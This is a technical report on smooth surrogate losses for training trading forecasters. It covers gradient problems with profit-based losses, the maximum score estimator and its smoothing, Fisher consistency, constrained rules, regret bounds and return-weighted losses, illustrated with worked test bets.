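# Smooth surrogate losses for training forecasters that make buy-or-sell decisions

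## Why trading profit cannot be used directly as a training loss

A surrogate loss is a formula that developers minimise when training a model because their real objective, which in trading is profit, is hard to optimise directly. An automated trading system usually contains a forecaster, a model that uses information available now, such as past prices, to predict a number such as an asset's return. The return is the percentage change in the asset's price over the next period, such as a day. A decision rule then turns the forecast into a trade. The simplest rule is to buy if the forecast is above zero and sell short if it is below. Selling short means borrowing the asset and selling it, which makes money if the price falls.

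Buying or selling leaves the trader with a position, which is how much of the asset the trader holds, from -1 (fully short) through 0 to +1 (fully long). Write f for the forecast and r for the return that follows. Under the simple rule, the position is sign(f), which is +1 when f is positive and -1 when f is negative, and the profit is sign(f)·r. The decision loss is the negative of this profit. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, cannot learn from this loss, even though it directly measures trading profit.

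### Gradient descent on a step

That standard way is gradient descent. A program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters were moved slightly on its own. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method works only if tiny changes to the parameters change the loss.

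Suppose the price rose by 1% on a day when the forecast f was -0.30%. The rule sold short and lost 1%. It would have lost the same amount if the forecast had been -0.20% or -0.01%. At +0.01%, it would have bought and gained 1%. The slope of profit with respect to f is therefore zero on both sides of f = 0 and undefined at f = 0, where profit jumps by two percentage points.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that train models on the quality of decisions, expresses the gradient as a product of three factors. In trading terms, these are how profit changes with the position, how the position changes with the forecast, and how the forecast changes with the model's parameters. The middle factor is zero, so the gradient is zero regardless of the size of the return or the forecast error, and each update leaves the parameters unchanged.

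Averaging over more days does not help, because the average of a thousand step functions is still flat between steps, with up to a thousand smaller steps. Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk had earlier proposed a loss function equal to the decision loss above. In *Generalized Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a Solution to Overfitting* (2024), they attribute the difficulty of training with it to the missing derivative at zero. The flat stretches seem to be the greater obstacle, since a forecast is almost never exactly zero.

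Profit can be optimized without gradients. A developer whose model has two or three parameters can try many values and keep the most profitable, and the 2023 survey covers tree-based and search-based methods that need no gradient. Neural networks have too many parameters for trial and error, so their developers mostly change the loss.

However, making the decision smooth is not always enough. A common remedy for linear programs, which are problems of finding the best choice under linear constraints, is to add a small quadratic penalty so that the best choice moves gradually as the forecast moves. In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) found that even with this penalty, the quality of the decision stays constant over large regions, where the gradient is zero.

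If a trader with a single asset picks the position p that maximises f·p - 0.05p², where f is the forecast in percent, the answer is p = 10f, capped at -1 and +1. This replaces the step with a ramp, but only for forecasts between -0.1% and +0.1%. A forecast of -0.30% is on the flat part beyond the ramp and still gets no gradient, which is usually called saturation. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues got lower decision losses on new data when they kept the smoothed problem but trained on a surrogate loss.

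A good surrogate has a useful slope where the decision loss has none, and *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) adds that it must still reflect decision quality. By this standard, ordinary forecasting losses are surrogates too. The most common is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (f - r)². On the day above, with f = -0.30 and r = 1, its slope is 2(f - r) = -2.6, so gradient descent correctly raises the forecast. Anyone who trains a trading forecaster by gradient descent is therefore already using a surrogate, and the surrogate's value depends on the decisions it leads to.

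### Two test bets

The right decision is known in the two cases below, which helps in comparing surrogates. The arithmetic for both is the author's own and ignores trading costs.

| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | +1% with probability 0.75, -2.5% with probability 0.25 | +1% with probability 0.90, -12% with probability 0.10 |
| Mean return | +0.125% | -0.3% |
| Median return | +1% | +1% |
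| Right decision | Buy | Sell short |
| Decision after training on MSE | Buy | Sell short |
| Decision after training on MAE | Buy | Buy |

The measure of a wrong decision is its regret, which is the profit of the best possible decision minus the profit of the decision taken. Selling bet B short earns 0.3% on average and buying it loses 0.3%, so the regret of buying is 0.6%. For bet A, the regret of selling short is 0.25%.

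The survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues measures regret against a decision-maker who knows the true outcome in advance. That decision-maker would earn 2.1% on average from bet B, so the regret is 1.8% for selling short and 2.4% for buying. The difference between the two regrets is 0.6% under either definition, so both definitions rank the decisions the same way.

When a forecaster that can only output a constant is trained under MSE, its best output is the mean. For bet B, the average squared error of a forecast f is 15.21 + (f + 0.3)², which is smallest at f = -0.3. This forecast is negative, so the rule correctly sells short. For bet A, the best forecast is +0.125, so the rule correctly buys.

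Minimizing the mean absolute error (MAE), the average of |f - r|, gives a different result. For bet B, raising the forecast slightly from f = -0.3 moves it closer to the outcome in nine cases out of ten and further away in one, so the average error falls. It keeps falling until f reaches +1, the median. Between the two outcomes, the average error is 2.1 - 0.8f, which is 2.34 at the mean and 1.3 at the median. A forecaster trained with MAE therefore predicts +1% and buys bet B, which loses money on average. It also correctly buys bet A, but only because that bet's median and mean have the same sign.

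Directional accuracy, the share of forecasts with the correct sign, is a popular alternative to error measures. It also fails on bet B, where always buying has a directional accuracy of 90% but loses money.

Even MSE is a poor guide when the forecast is off its optimum. For bet B, a forecast of +0.1% has a squared error of 15.37, barely above the minimum, but leads to the wrong decision, while a forecast of -2% has an error of 18.10 and leads to the right one. The 2023 survey gives a similar example, in which only one of two items, with true values of 2.5 and 3, can be taken. Predicting 1.5 and 3 leads to the better item and predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the worse one, but the squared error is the same. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) calls the mismatch structural, because a statistical loss leaves out the step from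 forecast to decision and the costs of carrying out the decision.

Still, MSE succeeds on both bets for a general reason. Given what the forecaster can observe, the expected profit of the sign rule is sign(f) times the expected return, so it is highest when f has the same sign as the expected return. Minimising expected MSE makes f equal to the expected return, so the signs match. Statisticians call a surrogate Fisher consistent if minimising its expected value also gives the best decision. MSE has this property for the sign rule, but MAE in general does not.

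So a forecaster that learned the mean exactly would need no special loss, but real forecasters don't, partly because they have limited data. In a sample of 100 past outcomes of bet B, seven or fewer are losses about 21% of the time. The sample average is then positive, and the forecaster buys. Training on profit would not prevent this mistake, because buying was the more profitable choice on those 100 outcomes. A special loss can help only if there is also some problem other than limited data.

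### A forecaster that is too simple

Suppose a forecaster sees one number x, which takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the expected returns at those values are -1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 2%. The best policy is to sell short at x = 0 and buy at every other value, for an average profit of 0.9%.

Suppose the forecaster is a straight line. No straight line passes through all five points, so the model is misspecified, meaning its class is too simple to contain the true relation. The line with the least squared error is -0.7 + 0.6x, which gives forecasts of -0.7, -0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7. At x = 1 it predicts a small loss, although the true expected return is a gain of 0.5%, so the rule sells short and the average profit drops to 0.7%.

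More data would not help, because this is already the best line by squared error, but moving it up slightly would. The line -0.5 + 0.6x predicts +0.1 at x = 1 and gives the correct decision at all five points. Trading on it earns the full 0.9%, although its squared distance from the true expectations is larger (0.22 against 0.18). Squared error gives a miss of 0.6 the same weight at x = 1 and x = 3, but only the miss at x = 1 loses money, because the forecast at x = 3 is well above zero anyway.

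The same example shows what gradient descent would run into if it worked on profit itself. Keep the slope at 0.6 and change only the intercept, the line's height at x = 0:

| Intercept | Where the rule sells short | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Nowhere | 0.5% |
| Between -0.6 and 0 | x = 0 | 0.9% |
| Between -1.2 and -0.6 | x = 0, 1 | 0.7% |
| Between -1.8 and -1.2 | x = 0, 1, 2 | 0.5% |
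| Between -2.4 and -1.8 | x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.3% |
| Below -2.4 | Everywhere | -0.5% |

Raising the intercept from its least-squares value of -0.7 by slightly more than 0.1 would add 0.2 percentage points of profit. But the gradient at -0.7 is zero, so it does not indicate that profit is higher nearby.

A better model could also fix the problem in this example, without a change of loss. A cubic curve fits the five points perfectly, so training it with MSE gives the correct decision everywhere. But real returns are mostly noise, and a flexible model fits the noise along with the signal, so developers often have good reason to keep their models simple. Five noiseless points can't establish whether a decision-based loss still beats MSE on noisy data, which is a question for regret theory.

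### Do accurate forecasts earn more in practice?

Economists noticed decades ago that a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when, by the usual error measures, a naive model often does about as well. They suggested that those measures may have little to do with what a forecast earns. They found only very weak relationships between the error statistics and profit, and concluded that least-squares regression may be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour.

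*Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) reports that, for forecasts of US Treasury bill interest rates, profit often correlated positively with root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE), so larger errors went with larger profits. Directional accuracy did correlate significantly with profit, which fits markets where gains and losses are similar in size. That correlation would not hold for bets with payoffs like those of bet B.

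In Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations, the value of forecasts with the same accuracy depended heavily on the market. They generated artificial forecasts with a chosen directional accuracy and traded them on futures prices, after costs. For a nearly risk-neutral trader in 1988, a year of forecasts that were right 55% of the time was worth about $6,400 per contract in soybeans and minus $1,700 in corn.

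They also ran a trading test on hog prices. Three sources supplied quarterly forecasts, and in each of 64 quarters a selection rule chose which one to follow. Following the source with the lowest MSE over the past year earned $341 a quarter on average, and following the one with the highest past profit earned $669. They conclude that MSE is a far inferior criterion, but the $328 gap could well be luck. Quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average has a standard error of roughly $260.

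*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports that a method named ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and dataset but was not the best on any economic measure. On data from the European exchange EPEX, reductions in error were not correlated with increases in profit per trade.

The largest public test is the M6 competition, a year-long contest with $300,000 in prizes. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues organised it and analysed the results in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023). The contest covered 100 assets, half large US stocks and half exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like a single stock), over twelve four-week rounds starting in March 2022. For each asset, teams submitted the probabilities that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from worst to best. They also submitted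 a portfolio, which could be long or short in any of the assets.

The organisers scored forecasts with the ranked probability score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and 0.16 for one that gives each quintile the same probability. They scored portfolios by return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The benchmarks were the uniform forecast and a portfolio with equal holdings of all 100 assets.

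Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the portfolio benchmark and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If the two results were independent, about 11 teams would be expected to beat both (38 × 47 / 163). Across the 138 teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and portfolio scores was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams by combined rank, but it fell to 0.12 among the top 5%. Both groups were selected afterwards using the same scores being compared, so these correlations are weak evidence.

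M6 did not test training losses, though. Teams did not have to base their portfolios on their forecasts, and many evidently didn't. Even the 15 most successful investors put no more money into the assets they forecast well than into the others. Of the 163 teams, 39 made one submission at the beginning and never updated it. The lack of a link between accuracy and profit is partly due to teams not using their own forecasts, which a fixed decision rule would prevent, and partly due to noise in the portfolio scores.

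### How much a trading result can prove

Most tests of surrogate losses are backtests, simulated runs of a trading rule on past prices. Researchers usually judge the results by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return (strictly, the average after subtracting the interest on a safe investment) divided by the standard deviation of returns. They usually annualise the ratio, which for daily data means multiplying it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year.

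A Sharpe ratio is an estimate, and often a very rough one. Take a strategy with n days of returns and a daily standard deviation of σ. Its average daily return has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing by σ gives an error of 1/√n for the daily Sharpe ratio, and annualising multiplies that by √252. Since n is 252 times the number of years, the 252 cancels:

standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√(years of data)

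The standard error of an estimated annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1 with one year of data, 0.5 with four years, and 0.32 with ten. A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 needs sixteen years of data for its expected result to be two standard errors above zero. Test bet A, taken once every trading day, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 and needs a little over two years to reach the same threshold.

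The rule assumes that each day's return is independent of the previous day's. When it isn't, the reported Sharpe ratio can be wrong too. Lo (2002) found in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that correlation between successive monthly returns can lead analysts to overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%.

Comparing two losses means comparing two Sharpe ratios over the same period. If the two strategies are about equally volatile and their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(2(1 - ρ)) times the 1/√(years) given above. The factor is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and a little under half at ρ = 0.9. Two forecasters that mostly take the same positions are therefore easier to tell apart than a reader would expect from their separate standard errors, but published tables of Sharpe ratios seldom give ρ.

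The M6 contest scored each portfolio by dividing its return over the whole contest by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Over 240 trading days, luck alone gives such a score a standard deviation of √240, or about 15. The scores of the 148 teams with original portfolios had a standard deviation of 9.8. Chance could account for this whole spread, although many teams held overlapping portfolios and so partly shared their luck. With scores this noisy, the correlation between forecast accuracy and portfolio score would be close to zero even if accurate forecasts really helped.

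Results also depend on how the backtest is built. In *Towards Financial World Modeling*, Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) trained networks on US share prices from 2008 to 2025 and turned their forecasts into trades in 2,448 ways, varying choices such as which stocks were eligible, how often the portfolio changed and how well the orders executed. These choices changed the Sharpe ratio substantially more than the choice of network did. A comparison between two losses is therefore informative only if the rest of the backtest stays fixed.

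The same experiment provides some evidence against the pessimistic reading of Leitch and Tanner. When Merchant and colleagues averaged over all those implementations, accuracy and the Sharpe ratio were strongly correlated. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between forecasts and returns, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. The best networks reached a rank correlation of about 0.03 at a horizon of fifteen minutes. An ordinary correlation of that size would let a forecaster cut its squared error by at most 0.03², or about 0.1%, so a forecaster worth trading on can have nearly the same MSE as a worthless one.

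## The maximum score estimator and what theory says about smoothing a threshold

Econometricians faced the problem of the flat step long before anyone trained a neural network to trade. In 1975 Charles Manski proposed fitting a yes-or-no rule by choosing the one that gets the most decisions right, a method called maximum score. Others have since worked out how fast the estimator converges, how smoothing affects it, and when a convex loss can replace it.

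### Counting correct decisions

Economists use yes-or-no rules to model choices such as whether a commuter drives or takes the train. Let x'b be the weighted sum of a person's known features x, with weights b. In Manski's model, the person answers yes when x'b + ε is at least zero, where ε represents all unobserved factors. The main assumption is that ε has a median of zero at every x. A yes is then more likely than a no exactly when x'b is positive, so the best prediction is the sign of x'b.

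Maximum score picks the b that predicts the most answers correctly. In a market, the answer is whether the price rose, x'b is the forecast, and the score is the directional accuracy. Profit only adds a weight for each day, the size of its return:

total profit = Σ|r| - 2 × (sum of |r| over the days when the forecast had the wrong sign)

Training on profit is therefore a weighted version of maximum score. Feng, Ning and Zhao (2019) study a weighted version for medical tests and treatments in *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension*. They note that the exact problem is generally NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly when there are many features.

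Maximum score is attractive because it requires few assumptions. The noise can have any shape and can be larger at some values of x than at others, which suits markets, where volatility changes all the time. However, the estimator converges slowly, which *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) attributes to the step function in the objective.

Suppose the rule has a single threshold and the estimate misses it by δ. Only the observations between the true and estimated thresholds get a different decision, and their share of the data is proportional to δ. Near the threshold, yes and no are almost equally likely, so each wrong decision lowers the score, on average, by an amount also proportional to δ. The expected score therefore drops by an amount of order δ². The noise in comparing average scores at the two thresholds comes from the same observations, about nδ of the n in the sample, and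 is about √(δ/n). The miss can be distinguished from noise only once δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens at about δ = n^(-1/3).

With a smooth objective such as squared error, the noise is about δ/√n, and the same comparison gives n^(-1/2), the usual "root-n" rate. Kim and Pollard derived the cube-root rate rigorously in 1990. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the root-n rate. For n = 10,000, which is about 40 years of daily returns, n^(-1/3) is 0.046 and n^(-1/2) is 0.010. The actual errors also depend on constants that differ from problem to problem.

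The rate is slow because the probability of a rise changes gradually at the threshold. If it jumps there, say from 40% to 60%, each misplaced observation lowers the expected score by a fixed amount, so the total drop is proportional to δ and the comparison gives a rate of 1/n. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) proved in *Asymptotic normality of a change plane estimator in fixed dimension* that a smoothed estimator gets within a logarithmic factor of this rate. Expected returns more plausibly pass through zero gradually, so the cube-root rate is probably the relevant one for trading.

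### Replacing the step with a curve

*A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) replaces the step with a curve K(x'b/h) that rises from 0 to 1, for example K(v) = 1/(1 + e^(-v)). The bandwidth h sets the width of the rise, and 1/h is its steepness. The estimator maximises the average of (2Y - 1)·K(x'b/h), where Y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. This objective has a gradient, so we can use gradient ascent.

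Choosing the curve's width h means trading bias against noise. The curve has a noticeable slope only within a few multiples of h from the threshold, so about nh observations determine the estimate, and its noise is of order 1/√(nh). A wider curve uses more observations, but the added ones are farther from the threshold and carry less information about its location. Including them adds a bias of order h^s, where s measures how smoothly the probabilities and the features' distribution vary near the threshold. The two errors are of the same order when h is of order n^(-1/(2s+1)), and the total error is then of order n^(-s/(2s+1)).

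For s = 2 and n = 10,000, and with all unknown constants set to 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Bandwidth h | Noise, 1/√(nh) | Bias, h² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.25 |

The best h gives an error of about 0.025, which is roughly half the unsmoothed method's 0.046 but still well above the 0.010 of a root-n rate. Horowitz showed that no estimator can converge faster under his assumptions. A larger s brings the rate closer to root-n, but it requires a curve K that dips below 0 and rises above 1 in places, which would make K an odd rule for sizing a position.

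At the best h, the bias is as large as the noise, so a confidence interval around the estimate is off-centre. Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, therefore uses a smaller h, which is called undersmoothing. Even then, standard significance tests can be badly wrong in samples of ordinary size. In his simulations, the bootstrap, which re-estimates the model on resampled data, largely fixed this.

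### Why the steepness has to grow with the data

The bias depends only on h. If a developer sets h = 0.158 and then collects a million observations instead of 10,000, the noise falls from 0.025 to 0.0025 but the bias stays at 0.025. With h = 0.063, both would be 0.004. An estimator with a fixed h is therefore generally not consistent, meaning it does not approach the right answer however much data there is. Horowitz avoids this by letting h shrink to zero as the sample grows, and Feng and colleagues likewise guarantee the right threshold only in that limit.

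A trading example (the author's own arithmetic) shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a signal x is spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, and the expected return at x is x + x² percent, so buying is right when x is above zero. A trader learns a threshold t by maximising the profit of a smooth position that rises in a straight line from -1 at t - h to +1 at t + h.

That profit is highest when the expected return averaged over the climb is zero, or t + t² + h²/3 = 0. The x² term raises this average, so the threshold has to move left. It is -0.031 when h = 0.3 and -0.0076 when h = 0.15. Halving h cuts the error to about a quarter, as expected for a bias of order h². More data would not reduce the error, because the calculation already uses the true expected returns.

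This mistake costs little money, though. With h = 0.3, the rule wrongly buys when x is between -0.031 and 0, where the expected return is almost zero. The regret is about 0.001 percentage points, compared with an average profit of 0.25%. When the expected return changes gradually around the threshold, lost profit grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so training with a fixed steepness can be inconsistent and still lose almost no profit.

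The inconsistency also depends on the scale of the forecast staying fixed. Doubling b changes no decision under the step rule, so Horowitz fixes one weight at 1 or -1. A neural network has no such restriction, and doubling its output has the same effect as halving h. A smooth position is equivalent to a weighted average of step positions with slightly different thresholds, so it cannot earn more than the best of them. Training therefore tends to scale the output up until the curve is almost a step. The steepness a developer sets is only a starting point, and the final steepness depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

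A steep curve is also hard to train on. With the logistic K above, an observation ten bandwidths from the threshold gets less than a five-thousandth of the gradient of an observation at the threshold. This is the same saturation problem as before. The smoothed objective also still has several peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at one that isn't the highest. Feng and colleagues address this by first solving the problem with a heavy penalty, then reducing the penalty in stages and starting each stage from the previous solution.

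Having many candidate features makes learning even slower. Feng and colleagues proved that the error is of order (k·log d / n)^(β/(2β+1)) for d features of which k matter, where β corresponds to s, and showed that no method can do much better. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, β = 2 and n = 10,000, this is 0.14, compared with 0.025 for a few features.

### Convex losses and Fisher consistency

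Most machine learning avoids the problem of multiple peaks by using a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function in which every local minimum is also a global one. For a linear forecaster, this lets gradient descent find the best fit reliably. (With a neural network the loss is convex in the forecast but not in the network's weights, so the guarantee is weaker.)

Let y be +1 if the price rose and -1 if it fell. The product y·f, called the margin, is positive when the forecast has the correct sign. The three best-known convex losses are functions of the margin m:

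- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m), which support vector machines use
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(-m)), which logistic regression and many neural networks use
- the exponential loss, e^(-m), which the boosting method AdaBoost uses

None of these surrogate losses counts wrong decisions, so it is not obvious that they share MSE's Fisher consistency. For up-or-down labels, a loss is Fisher consistent if, at every x where a rise and a fall are not equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected loss has the sign of the more likely outcome. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex function of the margin has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope.

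If a convex loss φ has φ'(0) < 0, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is positive when a rise is more likely than a fall. Let η be the probability of a rise at some x. The expected loss of a forecast f is η·φ(f) + (1 - η)·φ(-f), and its slope at f = 0 is (2η - 1)·φ'(0). When a rise is more likely, 2η - 1 is positive, so the slope is negative and raising f slightly above zero lowers the expected loss. Because the expected loss is convex, its minimum must be above zero. For the logistic loss, the best forecast is log(η/(1 - η)), which is 1.10 when η = 0.75. SPO+, a convex loss for choosing among several assets, has a similar guarantee under conditions on how returns are distributed.

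### Rules that have to stay simple

That argument treats each x separately, so it assumes the forecaster can output any number at every x. A straight line cannot do this, because changing its forecast at one x also changes its forecasts at other values of x.

Feng and colleagues give an example in which a perfect rule exists but minimising a convex loss does not find it. X follows a standard normal distribution, Z is 0.5 or 5 with equal probability, and the outcome is the sign of X - Z. The forecaster is X - θZ, so θ = 1 makes no mistakes. But at θ = 1 the expected hinge loss has a slope of -0.035 and the expected exponential loss a slope of -0.059, so training with either one moves θ above 1. This result depends on the weight on X being fixed. If the forecaster could multiply its whole output by a large number, the loss at θ = 1 would shrink towards zero.

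Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, studied which surrogate losses still lead to the best allowed rule when the best rule overall is excluded. The following example is this report's own, modeled on theirs. A signal takes three values, and rises and falls are equally large, so only directional accuracy matters.

| Signal | Share of days | Probability of a rise | Right decision |
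|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | Buy |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | Sell short |
| 2 | 40% | 75% | Buy |

A rule that makes the right decision at each value of the signal is correct on 78% of days. Suppose the rule must be monotone, meaning that if it buys at one value of the signal, it also buys at every higher value. The best such rule buys only when the signal is 2 and is correct on 62% of days. Always buying is correct on 58%.

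Suppose also that the forecaster can output any numbers whose signs respect the restriction. The hinge loss then leads to the 62% rule, while the logistic, exponential and squared losses all lead to always buying. The losses differ in how they weigh signal 0, where buying is right, against signal 1, where it is wrong. Under the hinge loss, the penalty for being on the wrong side is proportional to |2η - 1|, which is the accuracy lost through the mistake. The other losses give signal 0 too much influence because they penalise a mistake at η = 0.9 too heavily relative to one at η = 0.25.

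Kitagawa and colleagues proved that this holds in general. When the only restriction is on which sets of x the rule may buy at, the hinge loss and its rescaled versions are the only surrogate losses whose minimization always gives the best permitted rule. The result does not extend to straight lines. In the example above, the straight line with the lowest expected hinge loss is flat at +1, so it always buys, although the line x - 1.5 would buy only at 2.

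The hinge result can also require an exact minimum, which gradient descent never quite reaches. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common values of x, where the outcome is always a rise at the lower value and always a fall at the higher one. The forecast is not allowed to decrease as x increases, so it can be right at most half the time. Any constant forecast between -1 and 1 minimizes the hinge loss. Forecasts of -0.001 at the lower value and +0.001 at the higher one have a hinge loss only 0.001 above the minimum, but they are wrong every time.

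Linear rules do better under stronger assumptions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, replace the step in Manski's score with a strictly concave function, which amounts to training on a strictly convex loss such as the logistic. They show that this recovers the right linear rule, up to scale, when these conditions hold:

- The best possible rule really is linear.
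- The probability of a yes depends on the features only through the single sum x'b.
- Given that sum, the expected value of any other weighted sum of the features is proportional to it. This is true of elliptical distributions centred on zero, such as the normal, Student's t and Laplace distributions.
- Rules that point in different directions disagree on some share of the data.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which averaging the input of a concave function never lowers its expected value. For any candidate weights, replacing the forecast with its average given the true sum x'b therefore yields a score at least as high. By the third condition, this average is a multiple of x'b, so no other direction can score higher than the true one.

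Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two correlated features, 10,000 times for each setting. They measured the error as an angle, in radians, between the estimated and the true direction of b. With normally distributed features:

| Method | Error, n = 250 | Error, n = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 0.373 | 0.242 | 0.65 |
| Logistic | 0.202 | 0.101 | 0.50 |
| Pseudo-Huber | 0.184 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
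| Probit | 0.165 | 0.082 | 0.49 |

When the sample size quadruples, the error should shrink to 0.50 of its previous value under root-n convergence and 0.63 under cube-root convergence, and the simulations fit these predictions well. At n = 1,000, the logistic version is off by about 6 degrees and maximum score by about 14. However, the simulations satisfy all of the conditions, and their noise is logistic, as logistic regression assumes. Many trading features, such as volatility or volume, are strongly skewed and so not elliptical. Liu and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but a developer cannot easily check whether a dataset comes close enough to meeting them.

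### How surrogate error turns into decision error

Fisher consistency concerns a forecaster that has reached the minimum exactly. Real training stops short of it, and a surrogate regret bound limits how bad the decisions can then be. It has the form

excess decision error ≤ ψ(excess surrogate loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value, and ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0.

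For the logistic loss, ψ is roughly a square root. Suppose the probability of a rise is 57% and the forecast is just below zero, so the rule sells short. The expected logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the lowest possible is 0.683. The excess loss is only about 0.01, but the decision is right 43% of the time instead of 57%, an excess error of 0.14. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.014 would require an excess loss a hundred times smaller.

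This matters more in markets than in most uses of machine learning, because the probabilities are close to 50%. A forecaster that correctly identifies a 55% chance of a rise lowers the expected logistic loss from 0.693 to 0.688, a drop of less than 1%. The logistic loss, like MSE, therefore barely separates a useful forecaster from a useless one.

The hinge loss has a linear bound, under which an excess loss of 0.01 means an excess error of at most 0.01. But it has a kink at a margin of 1, and smooth losses are easier to optimise. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel–Young Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a loss that is convex and smooth and also has a linear bound, a combination that earlier work had suggested was impossible.

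Cao and colleagues start with Fenchel-Young losses, a family in which each loss comes from a function that measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Shannon entropy, for instance, gives the logistic loss. They add a second term to this function, based on the lowest decision error achievable at those probabilities. For a choice between buying and selling, that term has a kink at 50%, where the best decision changes. Converting the function into a loss turns the kink into a straight stretch in the loss.

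Applied to two decisions (the author's own working from their general formula), the loss at margin m is:

- log 2 + (1 - m)/2 when m is between -1 and 1
- log(1 + e^(1 - m)) when m is above 1
- -m + log(1 + e^(1 + m)) when m is below -1

The pieces join smoothly. Near the decision threshold the loss is a straight line, like the hinge, and further out it bends like the logistic loss. The table compares what each loss guarantees, again by the author's own calculation:

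| Loss | Excess decision error that an excess loss of 0.01 permits |
|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.01 |
| Convolutional Fenchel-Young | 0.02 |
| Squared, (1 - m)² | 0.10 |
| Logistic | 0.14 |
| Exponential | 0.14 |

The general bound of Cao and colleagues multiplies the excess loss by the number of possible decisions, which is two here. The drawback of the new loss is that a smooth loss with a linear bound cannot also be strongly convex, meaning curved enough everywhere to keep the forecast close to a single best value. The bound also assumes that the forecaster can output any number at every x. Cao and colleagues consider this reasonable for very large networks, but it does not hold for the straight lines above.

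These figures are all worst cases. For example, a forecast of +3 where the best value is +0.2 has a large excess logistic loss but still leads to the right decision.

### Weighting days by the size of the return

So far the labels have recorded only whether the price rose or fell. A Fisher-consistent loss for such labels leads to the best directional accuracy, not the best profit, so on test bet B it leads to buying, the losing trade.

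*Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to fix this for decisions where the two kinds of mistake cause unequal losses. The paper applies the method to pretrial detention, where the mistakes are wrongly releasing a defendant and wrongly holding one. The best rule is to choose yes when the probability that yes is correct exceeds a threshold c, which is the net loss from a wrong yes divided by the sum of the net losses from a wrong yes and a wrong no.

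In bet B, a trader who buys before a 12% fall loses 12% instead of gaining 12% by selling short, a difference of 24 percentage points. Selling short before a 1% rise costs 2 points by the same calculation. The trader should therefore buy only if the probability of a rise is above 24/26, or 0.923. It is 0.90, so the trader should sell short. In bet A the threshold is 5/7, or 0.714, and the probability of a rise is 0.75, so the trader should buy.

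Weighting each training example by the cost of getting it wrong has the same effect as computing the threshold, so a developer can skip that computation. Babii and colleagues prove this for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, a 2023 survey chapter, adds that the method avoids the hard search that exact maximum score requires. In trading the natural weight is |r|, and some researchers train trading models on a logistic loss weighted this way.

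| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rise | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Probability needed to justify buying | 0.714 | 0.923 |
| Logistic forecast, plain labels | 1.10 (buy) | 2.20 (buy) |
| Logistic forecast, weighted by size of return | 0.18 (buy) | -0.29 (sell short) |

Babii and colleagues assume that the costs are bounded and follow from what the decision-maker already knows, but a trader does not know the size of tomorrow's return. Kitagawa and colleagues cover this case, since they allow random weights as long as the average weight is finite. They show that a weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted one with adjusted probabilities. In bet B, rises have a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and falls 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the adjusted probability of a rise is 0.9/2.1, or 43%. Their conclusions about the hinge loss and restricted rules also hold for the weighted problem.

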